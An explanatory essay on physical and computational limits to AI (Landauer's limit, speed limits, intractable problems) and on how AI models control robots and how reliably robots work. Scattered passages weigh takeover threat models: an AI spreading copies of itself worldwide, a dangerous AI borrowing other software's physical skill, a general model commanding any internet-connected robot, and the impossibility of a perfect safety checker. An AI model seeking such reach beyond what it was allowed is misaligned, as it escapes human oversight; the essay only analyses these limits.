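When a computer erases a bit, it sets the bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. The laws that govern atoms never merge two different states into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that erasing a bit can release:

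E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) reports that experimenters have since come close to this limit by erasing a bit stored in a microscopic particle held by laser light.

The limit applies only to erasing information. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* recounts that John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must release this much heat, but this turned out to be false. A NOT operation swaps 0 and 1, so anyone can work out the input from the output, and no information is lost. An AND operation turns two bits into one and usually does lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could perform any calculation using only reversible steps, such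 as NOT, though it would need more time and memory.

A computer with a fixed amount of memory must eventually clear it. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine could store information while releasing almost no heat if someone kept supplying it with blank memory. But blanking that memory takes energy elsewhere, so the whole cycle still requires a minimum amount of energy.

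### Today's chips and a 20-watt brain

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. It also reports that the efficiency of graphics chips doubled about every 2.7 years, so at that rate the newest chips would be about twice as efficient. According to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits, or 16 to 64 bits for 16-bit numbers. Erasing 64 bits must release at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joule estimate is about 800,000 times the minimum.

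Published estimates of this gap vary enormously because they count different things. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a speculative paper on the economics of AI, counts a whole token, which is the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step.

| What the estimate counts | Energy used (joules) | Landauer limit (joules) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | about 3,500 |
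| One 16-bit operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 800,000 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | about 200 million |
| Producing one token | about 0.3 | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 10¹⁹ |

The ratio for tokens is of very little use to an engineer. It compares the energy used by the whole model with the energy needed to erase 12 bits. That figure is a working estimate for the output alone and leaves out the intermediate results that today's chips also erase.

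A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the Landauer limit. Takahashi estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, though this is very uncertain because nobody knows what should count as one operation in a neuron. If the estimate is right, a chip that used 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation would need 1,500 watts to match the brain's rate, not counting memory and cooling. The Landauer limit for the same work, at 64 bits per operation, is about 0.002 watts.

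The human brain is the best evidence that physical law doesn't cap machines below human ability, because it is a physical object that runs on 20 watts. A million brains use 20 megawatts, a small fraction of a large power station's output. Nobody knows how to build a machine that works like a brain, but this is a gap in engineering knowledge rather than a physical limit.

### Why engineering limits come first

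Most of the energy in a modern chip probably goes into charging wires. Charging a wire takes ½CV², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. A 1 cm wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹² farads, so charging it to 0.65 volts takes about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is more than the arithmetic itself takes. Fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, so designers try to use each fetched number many times.

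Reliability also takes energy, because at the Landauer limit the random motion of molecules would often flip a stored bit. Ho and colleagues think a reliable bit needs 10 to 100 times as much energy. Adding up the energy used by transistors, wires and leaking current, they estimate that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that ceiling in the mid-2040s, while still using roughly 10,000 times the Landauer limit.

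*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design for a chip that helps robots plan their movements, likewise calls Landauer's limit the ultimate minimum for energy use but treats the switching energy of transistors as the more realistic one. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a device reaches Landauer's limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, so any calculation that finishes in a finite time must release more heat than the limit.

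Even this engineering ceiling isn't obviously low enough to be reassuring, since a 20-watt chip at the ceiling would perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly nine times Takahashi's estimate for the brain. The comparison is crude because a 4-bit operation may do less than whatever a neuron does. Ho and colleagues also left out reversible chips, which could in principle exceed the ceiling.

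### The fastest possible computer

Energy also limits speed. To compute, a machine has to pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes a time of at least

t ≥ h/(4E)

where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have. The proof assumes an isolated system. Going back and forth between two states can reach this speed, but a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, at about 3 × 10³³ changes a second for each joule. The bound is established physics, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies exactly which systems reach it.

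Lloyd applied the bound to a computer with a mass of 1 kg and a volume of 1 litre. Its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (E = mc²), which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He calculated its memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, from the number of states it could be in.

His figures assume that the computer turns all of its mass into energy and keeps complete control of it. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it could make no more than one error in 10 billion operations. Even then, it would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun does.

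For ordinary matter, Lloyd suggests storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, which would allow about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Even if each of those counts as 10,000 elementary steps, Lloyd's figure is 10²¹ times higher. Nobody knows how to build his machine, but a computer that reached only a trillionth of his figure would still be about a billion times faster than an H100.

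### Signal delay

The speed of light is a tighter limit. In a billionth of a second, light travels about 30 cm in air but only about 20 cm in glass fibre. An H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so even in a vacuum light covers only 16 cm between ticks. A computer much larger than that has to spend time waiting for signals to travel between its parts, unless it can divide the work so that the parts seldom need to communicate.

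Signal delay affects physical control over long distances. A signal takes a tenth of a second to travel through 20,000 km of fibre. If a robot's sensors detect a cup slipping and send that data to a computer on the other side of the world, the cup will have fallen about 20 cm before a command comes back. A computer that has to respond within a thousandth of a second must be less than 100 km away by fibre, even if it computes its answer instantly.

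Takahashi argues that such delays limit how far a single AI can spread and still act as one. It could place copies of itself around the world in advance, but each copy would have to use its own judgement until messages arrived, and the copies might reach different decisions. Any intelligence faces this limit, but people communicate over the same cables and also take about a fifth of a second to react to a light. An AI could also leave fast corrections to a small computer next to the machine it controls.

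### Problems that take too many steps

Some problems grow so quickly with size that faster computers barely help. For example, two quantum particles that can each be up or down have four joint arrangements (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down). In quantum mechanics, each arrangement has its own number, which determines how likely a measurement is to find it. Describing n such particles therefore takes 2ⁿ numbers.

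A good laptop can store the billion or so numbers needed to describe 30 particles, which take up about 17 gigabytes. The numbers for 50 particles take up 18 million gigabytes. Describing 300 particles takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, while Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter and radiation in the universe can store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would have enough memory for only 97 particles.

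This problem arises when an ordinary computer has to simulate particles exactly, whatever state they are in. In many materials, each particle is strongly linked only to its neighbours, so a much shorter description works well. A quantum computer could also avoid the problem in many cases, because its bits follow the same rules as the particles, and about 300 bits could represent 300 particles.

Planning can be hard in a similar way. A lorry that must visit 30 towns and return has about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes. Some methods can find the shortest in roughly a trillion steps, without trying every route, but the work still at least doubles with each extra town. Nobody has found a method that is quick for every map, or proved that none exists. Takahashi points out that when work grows like this, extra computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. A computer 1,000 times as fast can handle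 only about ten more towns. He concludes that an AI would need overwhelmingly more computing power than its rivals to be sure of beating them.

### When an approximate answer is enough

The lorry doesn't need the shortest route, though. A computer can quickly find the shortest road network that connects all the towns, and the lorry can visit every town by driving along each road in that network once in each direction. This trip is at most twice as long as the best one, because the best round trip also connects all the towns and so can't be shorter than the network. Route-planning software usually does much better than this guarantee.

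A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link of a 100-link chain could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. An exact quantum simulation of its atoms is also infeasible. Yet DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 model predicted many protein structures in a 2020 contest with typical errors of about the width of an atom.

It did this without solving the underlying physics exactly. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and gave it the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together as a protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein. Natural proteins are also easier to predict than the worst case, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably, often in less than a second.

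AlphaFold 2 is much less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape, and it often misses the effect of changing a single amino acid. Approximations like this tend to fail on cases unlike the examples they were built from. They also fail when small errors grow, as in a long weather forecast, or when a nearly right answer is worthless.

Encryption is designed so that a guessed key with even one wrong bit reveals nothing. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If a computer erased one bit per guess at the Landauer limit, trying every key would take about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Reversible or quantum computers could reduce that energy, but the search would still be hopeless. Encryption therefore protects people against guessing, but an attacker can still steal the key or trick someone into handing it over.

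The protection also depends on wrong guesses giving no hint of how close they were. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) uses Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations over the history of the universe to argue that a blind search couldn't be guaranteed to find a rule longer than about 400 bits. But if the searcher could test a 400-bit rule ten bits at a time, each of the 40 pieces would have 1,024 possibilities, and finding the whole rule would take at most 40,960 tries. Özkural's framework is speculative, but he sensibly concludes that learning in steps is extremely important. Scientists and engineers also mostly work in steps, which is one reason calculations about blind search are a poor guide to what they can achieve.

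Computational limits can also make it harder to keep AI systems safe. Mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever take a given action. So nobody can write a perfect checker for all possible AI systems, although people can still test particular ones.

### Walsh and Yampolskiy on the limits of intelligence

In his "limits of intelligence" argument, Walsh adds that intelligence may have limits that don't follow directly from physics or mathematics. His example is Dunbar's number. Among primates, species with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh argues that intelligence is also complex, so it may have similar limits. He sees no reason to assume that such a limit is either close to human intelligence or far above it.

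He is more careful about computational hardness than many who repeat the argument. He concedes that most hardness results concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of using rules of thumb on problems that are intractable in theory. But he adds that these rules also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers will be unable to solve some problems.

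Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that limits exist but replies that they "may be far beyond our capacity to get to them in practice". He adds that a superintelligence would not have to solve unsolvable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Walsh gives the example of gains that halve each time and never add up to 2. Yampolskiy counters with the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which grows without limit even though each gain is smaller than the last. The series grows very slowly, passing 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 after about 272 million. An AI that improved like this would have no ceiling, but its gains would be too slow for a runaway increase in intelligence.

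Some of Yampolskiy's other replies are weak. There is no accepted evidence for his suggestion that physical constants may be changing. He also suggests that other kinds of computing would avoid most of the limits set by computational complexity. Quantum computers help with some problems, but computer scientists don't expect them to make the hardest planning problems easy.

Yampolskiy has the stronger argument about the limits that can be quantified, because those on energy and speed are many orders of magnitude above what today's machines reach. Nobody has measured anything like Dunbar's number for AI, so Walsh's suggestion remains possible but gives no reason to expect a limit at a safe level.

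### Recent work on thermodynamic limits

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to derive limits on AI from Landauer's principle. Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how many bits a system learns per joule. At room temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. They calculate that the larger of two small language models gained about 0.1 bits for each extra joule of training. They acknowledge that the comparison depends on their choices, since testing the models on twice as much text would double the result. They attribute the diminishing returns from training larger models to algorithms and engineering losses, not to thermodynamics.

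*Information Physics of Intelligence* claims to prove that every step of inference must release kT ln 2 of heat. This contradicts Bennett's result on reversible computing, which the same paper describes, so the claim is speculative at best. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) warns that waste heat from computing could become a limit for the whole planet, but this assumes that computing will keep growing faster than exponentially.

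In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari ask when self-improvement could run away. If capability I improves at a rate of aIᵖ, then with p above 1 it becomes infinite after a finite time

T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the starting capability. With a start of 1, p = 2 and a = 0.1 per year, that takes ten years. With p = 1, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. The mathematics is standard, but applying it requires a scale for capability. The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend measures how far a system's errors have fallen towards an irreducible minimum. No system can get past that minimum, so capability could never become infinite on their own scale.

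*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) describes a neural network as a set of springs that link the numbers in each layer to those in the next. Setting the input makes the springs settle into positions that represent the answer. If the input changes slowly enough, the springs return all the energy put into them, so running the network uses no energy. At the network's fastest useful speed, the minimum is about kT for each number in the widest layer. For a layer of 10,000 numbers, this is 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per answer, less than a thousandth of what the chips measured by Ho and colleagues use for one operation. Learning takes more energy, at least a few kT for each stored weight, however slowly it happens.

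Tkachenko derived these results for an idealized machine and checked them in simulation. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) also uses simulation, and estimates that hardware driven by random thermal motion could recognize handwritten digits with less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital chip uses. Engineers have built small devices of this general kind, but the processor Tkachenko cites has only eight cells.

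## How AI models control a body

Physical law allows machines to move as well as people do. What a robot can do today depends largely on its control interface, the level at which a model commands the machine. At the lowest level, the model sets the force of every motor. At the highest, it gives instructions like "chop the onions." The same model can be very bad at one level and fairly competent at another.

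### Five ways to move a plate

Suppose a robot arm with seven joints has to move a plate from a counter to a stove. If the model commands motor forces, it must output seven numbers many times a second, one for each joint, and the forces must hold the arm up as well as move it. A half-kilogram plate held 70 cm out from the shoulder joint puts a turning force of about 3.4 newton-metres on that joint, and the arm's own weight adds more. If the model compensates for the plate's weight too late, the arm sags.

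Engineers usually spare the model this work by letting it command the gripper's position. The model outputs how far the gripper should move and turn and whether its fingers should close, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. This calculation is called inverse kinematics. For a simplified arm with two links of length L, the elbow has to bend from straight by an angle b to put the gripper at a distance r from the shoulder, where

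cos b = (r² − 2L²) / (2L²)

If the arm's two links are each 40 cm long and the plate is 60 cm away, the elbow bends by about 83°. A motor controller then measures each joint's angle and adjusts the force until the joint reaches its target angle.

*Embo-Harness* (2026) tested how much this help matters to GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed 20 per cent of tasks when it had to command the joints directly, and 40 per cent when it had to give a separate movement for each of several successive frames instead of a position for the gripper to reach. Both results were well below its usual score, so the researchers doubt that Astra's skill comes mainly from having learned how robots move. The skill may come more from judging where the gripper should go.

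A model can also write a program that moves the arm. The program might lower the gripper until a force sensor registers the plate, close the fingers, and try again if they have closed on nothing. It can check the sensor hundreds of times a second without waiting for the model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the model calls one tool at a time. The model then has to run again whenever a step depends on the previous result, and each time it processes the growing record of earlier results. The paper reports that Astra used 65 per cent fewer tokens and had a 14 per cent higher success rate with more efficient control.

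At the next level, the model sends simple commands to a trained movement policy, a neural network that turns them into coordinated movement. A walking robot's policy may take only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn, and compute the leg movements from those. At the highest level, the model gives an instruction in words, such as "put the plate on the stove", and a robot model carries it out.

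At each higher level of control, the model giving the commands needs less physical skill because other software supplies more of it. This weakens the sceptic's premise that a dangerous AI would need physical skill of its own, though someone still has to provide that software and a compatible robot.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Researchers first used language models for high-level planning. In SayCan, which Google's researchers released in April 2022, a language model split a request into steps. For a request to clean up a spill, the steps might include fetching a rag and going to the spill. Separate software controlled the robot's movements. The robot had to pause while a remote model answered, which *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) calls "stop-and-think".

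A year later, Google researchers created RT-2 by further training a model that handled pictures and text on 130,000 robot demonstrations. It learned to output the gripper's position and rotation as numbers. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, RT-2 was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Its largest version had 55 billion parameters and needed four AI chips outside the robot. Most robot models built since then follow its basic design, according to Understanding AI.

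π0, from Physical Intelligence, is a much smaller VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, explain, it receives two or three camera pictures, an instruction and the current joint angles. Most of the network is an existing picture-and-text model, which brings general knowledge such as what a plate looks like. A smaller part, the action expert, produces a "chunk" of 50 successive movements. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a chunk lasts one second.

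The action expert turns random noise into a movement in ten steps, much as a video generator turns noise into a video. To train it, the engineers mixed recorded movements with noise:

mixture = τ × recorded movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the mixture, the pictures and the instruction, and learns to predict the change from the noise to the recording. If the demonstrator turned a joint to 5° and the noise was −3°, the correct change is 8°. When the trained network controls a robot, it might start at −3°, add a tenth of its predicted change at each of ten steps, and finish at about 5°.

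This method helps because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators carried the plate around the left side of a pot and half around the right. A network trained to output the average movement would steer into the pot, but one that starts from random noise can settle on either path.

Physical Intelligence first trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of varied robot data, then on smaller sets of good demonstrations. The clumsier recordings in the first set are useful because they show robots recovering from mistakes. A model trained only on flawless demonstrations would have few examples of what to do after dropping a shirt.

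Chunks save computing time, but the robot doesn't use new pictures while it carries out a chunk. The faster robots in the π0 tests carried out half of each chunk before the model computed another. A robot could therefore go up to half a second without detecting that the plate was slipping.

### World-action models and Cosmos 3

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns which movements tend to follow which pictures. Given a picture of a plate on a counter, a world-action model would produce the arm's next movements and a compressed video prediction of the plate leaving the counter.

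Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a model of this kind with two linked networks. The "reasoner" handles text and pictures, while the "generator" produces video, sound and movements by removing noise, and can draw on the reasoner's results. In the training clips, each movement sits between the video from before it and the video from after it. By hiding different parts of a clip, the engineers train the generator for three jobs:

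| What they hide | What the model learns to work out |
|---|---|
| The later video | What a given movement will do |
| The movements | Which movements caused a visible change |
| Both | What to do next and what will happen as a result |

The last of these controls a robot. The model can also learn from the movements of people's hands and of cars, because Nvidia converts all these movements into the same format of shifts and turns. Su and colleagues recommended something similar when they argued that video alone might not teach a machine physics.

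Nvidia's comparisons give that idea some support. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, a version first trained on many kinds of movement completed 39.7 per cent, while one trained on recordings of the test robot without that first stage completed 30.2 per cent. π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 28.1 per cent. But another world-action model, DreamZero, did slightly worse than π0.5, so predicting video doesn't by itself make a robot model better.

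Cosmos 3 comes in sizes of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, and Nvidia built its robot version on the 16-billion model. The robot version outputs 32 joint positions at a time, enough for about two seconds of movement, and needs two workstation graphics cards. To save time, it never converts its predicted video into viewable pictures. Nvidia intends the smallest size to run on computers on board a machine. Developers can also use Cosmos 3 to make training videos of rare events, such as near misses, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*.

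*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world-action models as the two main designs for robot models, and presents direct control by a general-purpose model as a promising alternative.

### Why large models respond slowly

To compute an output, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, π0's parameters take up 6.6 gigabytes, which a good graphics card can read in about 7 milliseconds. A trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would take 2 seconds to read at the same rate. Data centres reduce this time by splitting the work among many chips, and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. But a general-purpose model also produces its answer one token at a time, often after long reasoning, whereas π0 computes all 50 movements together.

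*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, estimates that keeping a legged robot balanced takes roughly 83 decisions a second. The general-purpose models in the study made between 0.2 and 0.4 a second, even without extended reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version | 55 billion | 1 to 3 commands a second |
| OpenVLA, a VLA from 2024 | 7 billion | about 6 commands a second |
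| π0 | 3.3 billion | 50 commands in 73 milliseconds |
| General-purpose models in Anthropic's tests | mostly unpublished | 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second |

The table is only a rough comparison because its figures come from different hardware. Even so, the general-purpose models would have to be 200 to 400 times as fast to balance a legged robot. At their fastest, they make one decision every 2.5 seconds. In that time, the lean of a metre-long pole would grow about 2,500-fold if nothing corrected it.

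A slow model can still control a robot arm bolted to a table, because the arm won't fall over while it waits. In a test described in *Understanding Robots*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, while a specialized robot model took seven seconds. Newer models aren't necessarily faster. In a simulated test by Nvidia's researchers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than specialized robot models but took about 18.6 seconds per decision, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

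Better software can recover much of the lost time without a new model. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve, a company that tests robots, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. After Robocurve let Astra adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, up from five in ten before, although ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well.

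### Anthropic's robot tests

*Claude plays robotics*, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of control interfaces so far. Berman and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose models from several companies in simulation on simple devices, an arm, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, and a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. They also ran tests on a real Go2. Depending on the task, a model commanded the movements directly, wrote a controller in Python, trained a new movement policy, or gave commands to an existing one.

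In the tests on simple devices and the low-level tests on legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while the model worked out its next command. Without the pause, most direct attempts would have failed simply because the model was too slow. The results therefore estimate what these models could do if they were much faster, and overstate what they could do with a real robot. The simulator kept running during the arm tests, where delay matters less.

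On the simple devices, newer models improved mainly by learning from failed attempts. Their first tries were seldom much better than those of older models. One device was a new pinball-like game in which the model had to keep a ball in the air. Every model did poorly at controlling the flippers directly.

Models controlled the legged robots far better by writing code than by commanding the motors directly. Several wrote Python controllers that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, about as long as the task required. Claude Opus 4.6 could also balance it by direct control, but couldn't get it to stand up that way. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by direct control, by code or by training a policy for up to four hours. Newer models were somewhat better at keeping it balanced once it was upright.

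The arm tests used LIBERO, a set of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received camera images and force readings and chose the gripper's next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5 per cent). Allowing for chance, its true success rate was probably between 3 and 10 per cent. Several models never succeeded, but the newer ones more often reached and grasped the right object.

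One small tool let the model place a cursor on the gripper camera's picture and find out what was there and how far away it was. With it, Mythos Preview's success rate on a ten-task subset rose from 6 to 32 per cent. Coloured depth maps, which contain much the same information, made little difference. A compass reading also helped models steer the Go2. This agrees with the SpaceAct results, in which exact positions removed most of the models' errors. Extra reasoning usually didn't help and slowed the models down.

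The researchers also paired the models with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each arm movement for the model to accept, change or replace. Every model did much better than it had alone, but worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct alone succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview did worse here than two older Claude models because it overruled good proposals too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete, some supervisors succeeded, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A supervisor seems to help mainly on tasks the robot model can't handle alone, though the evidence from the new tasks comes from only 36 attempts per model.

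With a trained walking policy, the models only had to choose the Go2's speed and direction. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tests of navigation and spatial memory. It learned to plan a route down a short L-shaped hallway after one practice run, but neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a longer course after twenty runs.

The models had similar problems controlling the real Go2. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a rubbish bin to the left of a crosshair on the camera picture, but classed the way as clear and walked the robot into the bin. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging towards a table's reflection in a glass door. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors.

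Models released since September have beaten the earlier results with robot arms. In Robocurve's test of placing a block in a bowl, for instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5 per cent of the time and Astra 95 per cent. It is less clear whether any model has beaten the humanoid result. In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested newer ones on a simulated G1, but Laurente-Ticong reports that a separate controller kept the robot balanced. So that benchmark doesn't test whether a newer model could get the humanoid to its feet on its own.

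### One large model or two cooperating ones

Astra's success has divided roboticists over whether general-purpose models will replace robot models or supervise them. OpenAI has moved some way towards replacing robot models. It closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its work on general-purpose models, unwire.hk reports. The company says the researchers had expected to build on video models such as its own Sora, but found that Astra and similar models could control robots directly.

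The biggest effect would be on the number of robots an AI could use. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT professor Isola points out that giving a robot AI has so far been a deliberate engineering project for each type of machine. A general-purpose model running in a data centre could instead operate any robot that exposes its sensors and motors over the internet, perhaps after only a software update. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way are still slower, less reliable and much less capable than dedicated systems, and notes that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers.

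Recent progress gives the replacement camp some support. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on real robot arms and found that performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That is roughly a fivefold improvement, but it covers only four months, and a score with a maximum can't keep doubling for long. Even the best models still needed too many actions to finish the tasks within a practical limit.

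People who expect robot models to survive first cite large models' slow reactions and their dependence on an internet connection. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need its own small model in case the connection failed. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University also expects robots to need small onboard models. A more intelligent large model wouldn't remove this need, because a robot that lost its connection couldn't use any model in a data centre.

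AI models also do poorly on tasks that require precise contact. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model succeeded on 73.2 per cent of short tasks, more than the robot models it was compared with, but on only 11.3 per cent of tasks that required precise contact. Slow feedback could explain this, although such tasks are hard for other reasons too.

A robot can divide the work between a slow model that interprets the task and a fast one that moves the body. Figure, a humanoid robot maker, uses this design with a fast model of only 80 million parameters, according to Serendeep Blog's *VLA Models Demystified*. Black and colleagues also had a larger model break tasks into short instructions for π0. This arrangement resembles SayCan's, but the models at both levels are far more capable.

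Robot models may become more general. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild each showed a model that could do a new task after a single human demonstration. When Generalist's model had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper without being told to. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist, credits large amounts of physical data for this, and robot companies already collect such data in factories. He thinks it is too early to tell which existing design will win in the long run.

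The outcome matters less to the question of danger than to these companies. A general-purpose model that can only supervise needs a robot that already has a competent policy, but Berman and colleagues say walking policies are already widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. They warn that testing a model on its own will understate what it can do with such software. A slow model can also write a fast controller in advance, as several did with the Python code that balanced the Go2.

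## How reliably robots do real tasks

Clearing a table after dinner takes dozens of separate movements, and one bad movement can spoil the job. If a robot gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. A 50-step task would then succeed about 61 per cent of the time at 99 per cent reliability per step, but only about 0.5 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. Roboticists call this compounding error. To finish a 50-step task nine times out of ten, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

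Multiplying the success rates of individual steps often underestimates how often robots complete long tasks, because real errors are rarely independent. Suppose one robot in a hundred had a bent gripper and failed at everything, while the other 99 never failed. The average success rate would be 99 per cent per step, and 99 per cent of 50-step tasks would succeed, compared with the roughly 60 per cent that multiplication predicts.

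### What recovery changes

A robot that misses a cup can usually try again, whereas one that knocks the cup onto the floor has failed for good. Suppose a robot gets a step right on 90 per cent of attempts, misses harmlessly on 9 per cent, and does something it can't undo on 1 per cent. If it notices every miss and keeps trying, it eventually completes the step with probability

s/(s + u)

where s is the chance of success on one attempt and u is the chance of an error that it can't undo. Harmless misses drop out because they only send the robot back to the start of the step. The result is 98.9 per cent per step, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5 to 58 per cent. If only one attempt in 1,000 did lasting damage, it would rise to 95 per cent.

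A clumsy robot that can recover may therefore finish more tasks than a precise one that can't. In this example, retries add only about 10 per cent more attempts. But they don't help the robot with the bent gripper, which will miss again, and a robot that doesn't notice a miss won't retry. Recovery also turns many failures into delays, so a success rate means little unless the testers state how much time they allowed.

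### Which tasks robots can already do

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For each task, they chose the robot that did it best and examined its success rate, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots now in use.

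| Status in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting the seabed, cables or pipes underwater |
| Limited use in the real world | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Handling parcels on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
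| Only fragments of the task shown | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Three of the top four tasks are mainly navigation. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates small errors, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Warehouse picking works because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it stands in an area closed to people and calls for help with items it can't handle.

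Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, possibly 99.9 per cent. A robot handling 300 items an hour would fail about once every three hours at 99.9 per cent, whereas at 95 per cent it would fail 15 times an hour and somebody would have to stand beside it. A humanoid made by Figure handled parcels for an hour on uncut video, with a claimed accuracy of 95 per cent, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Rivière and Denain classed that task as working only in the laboratory.

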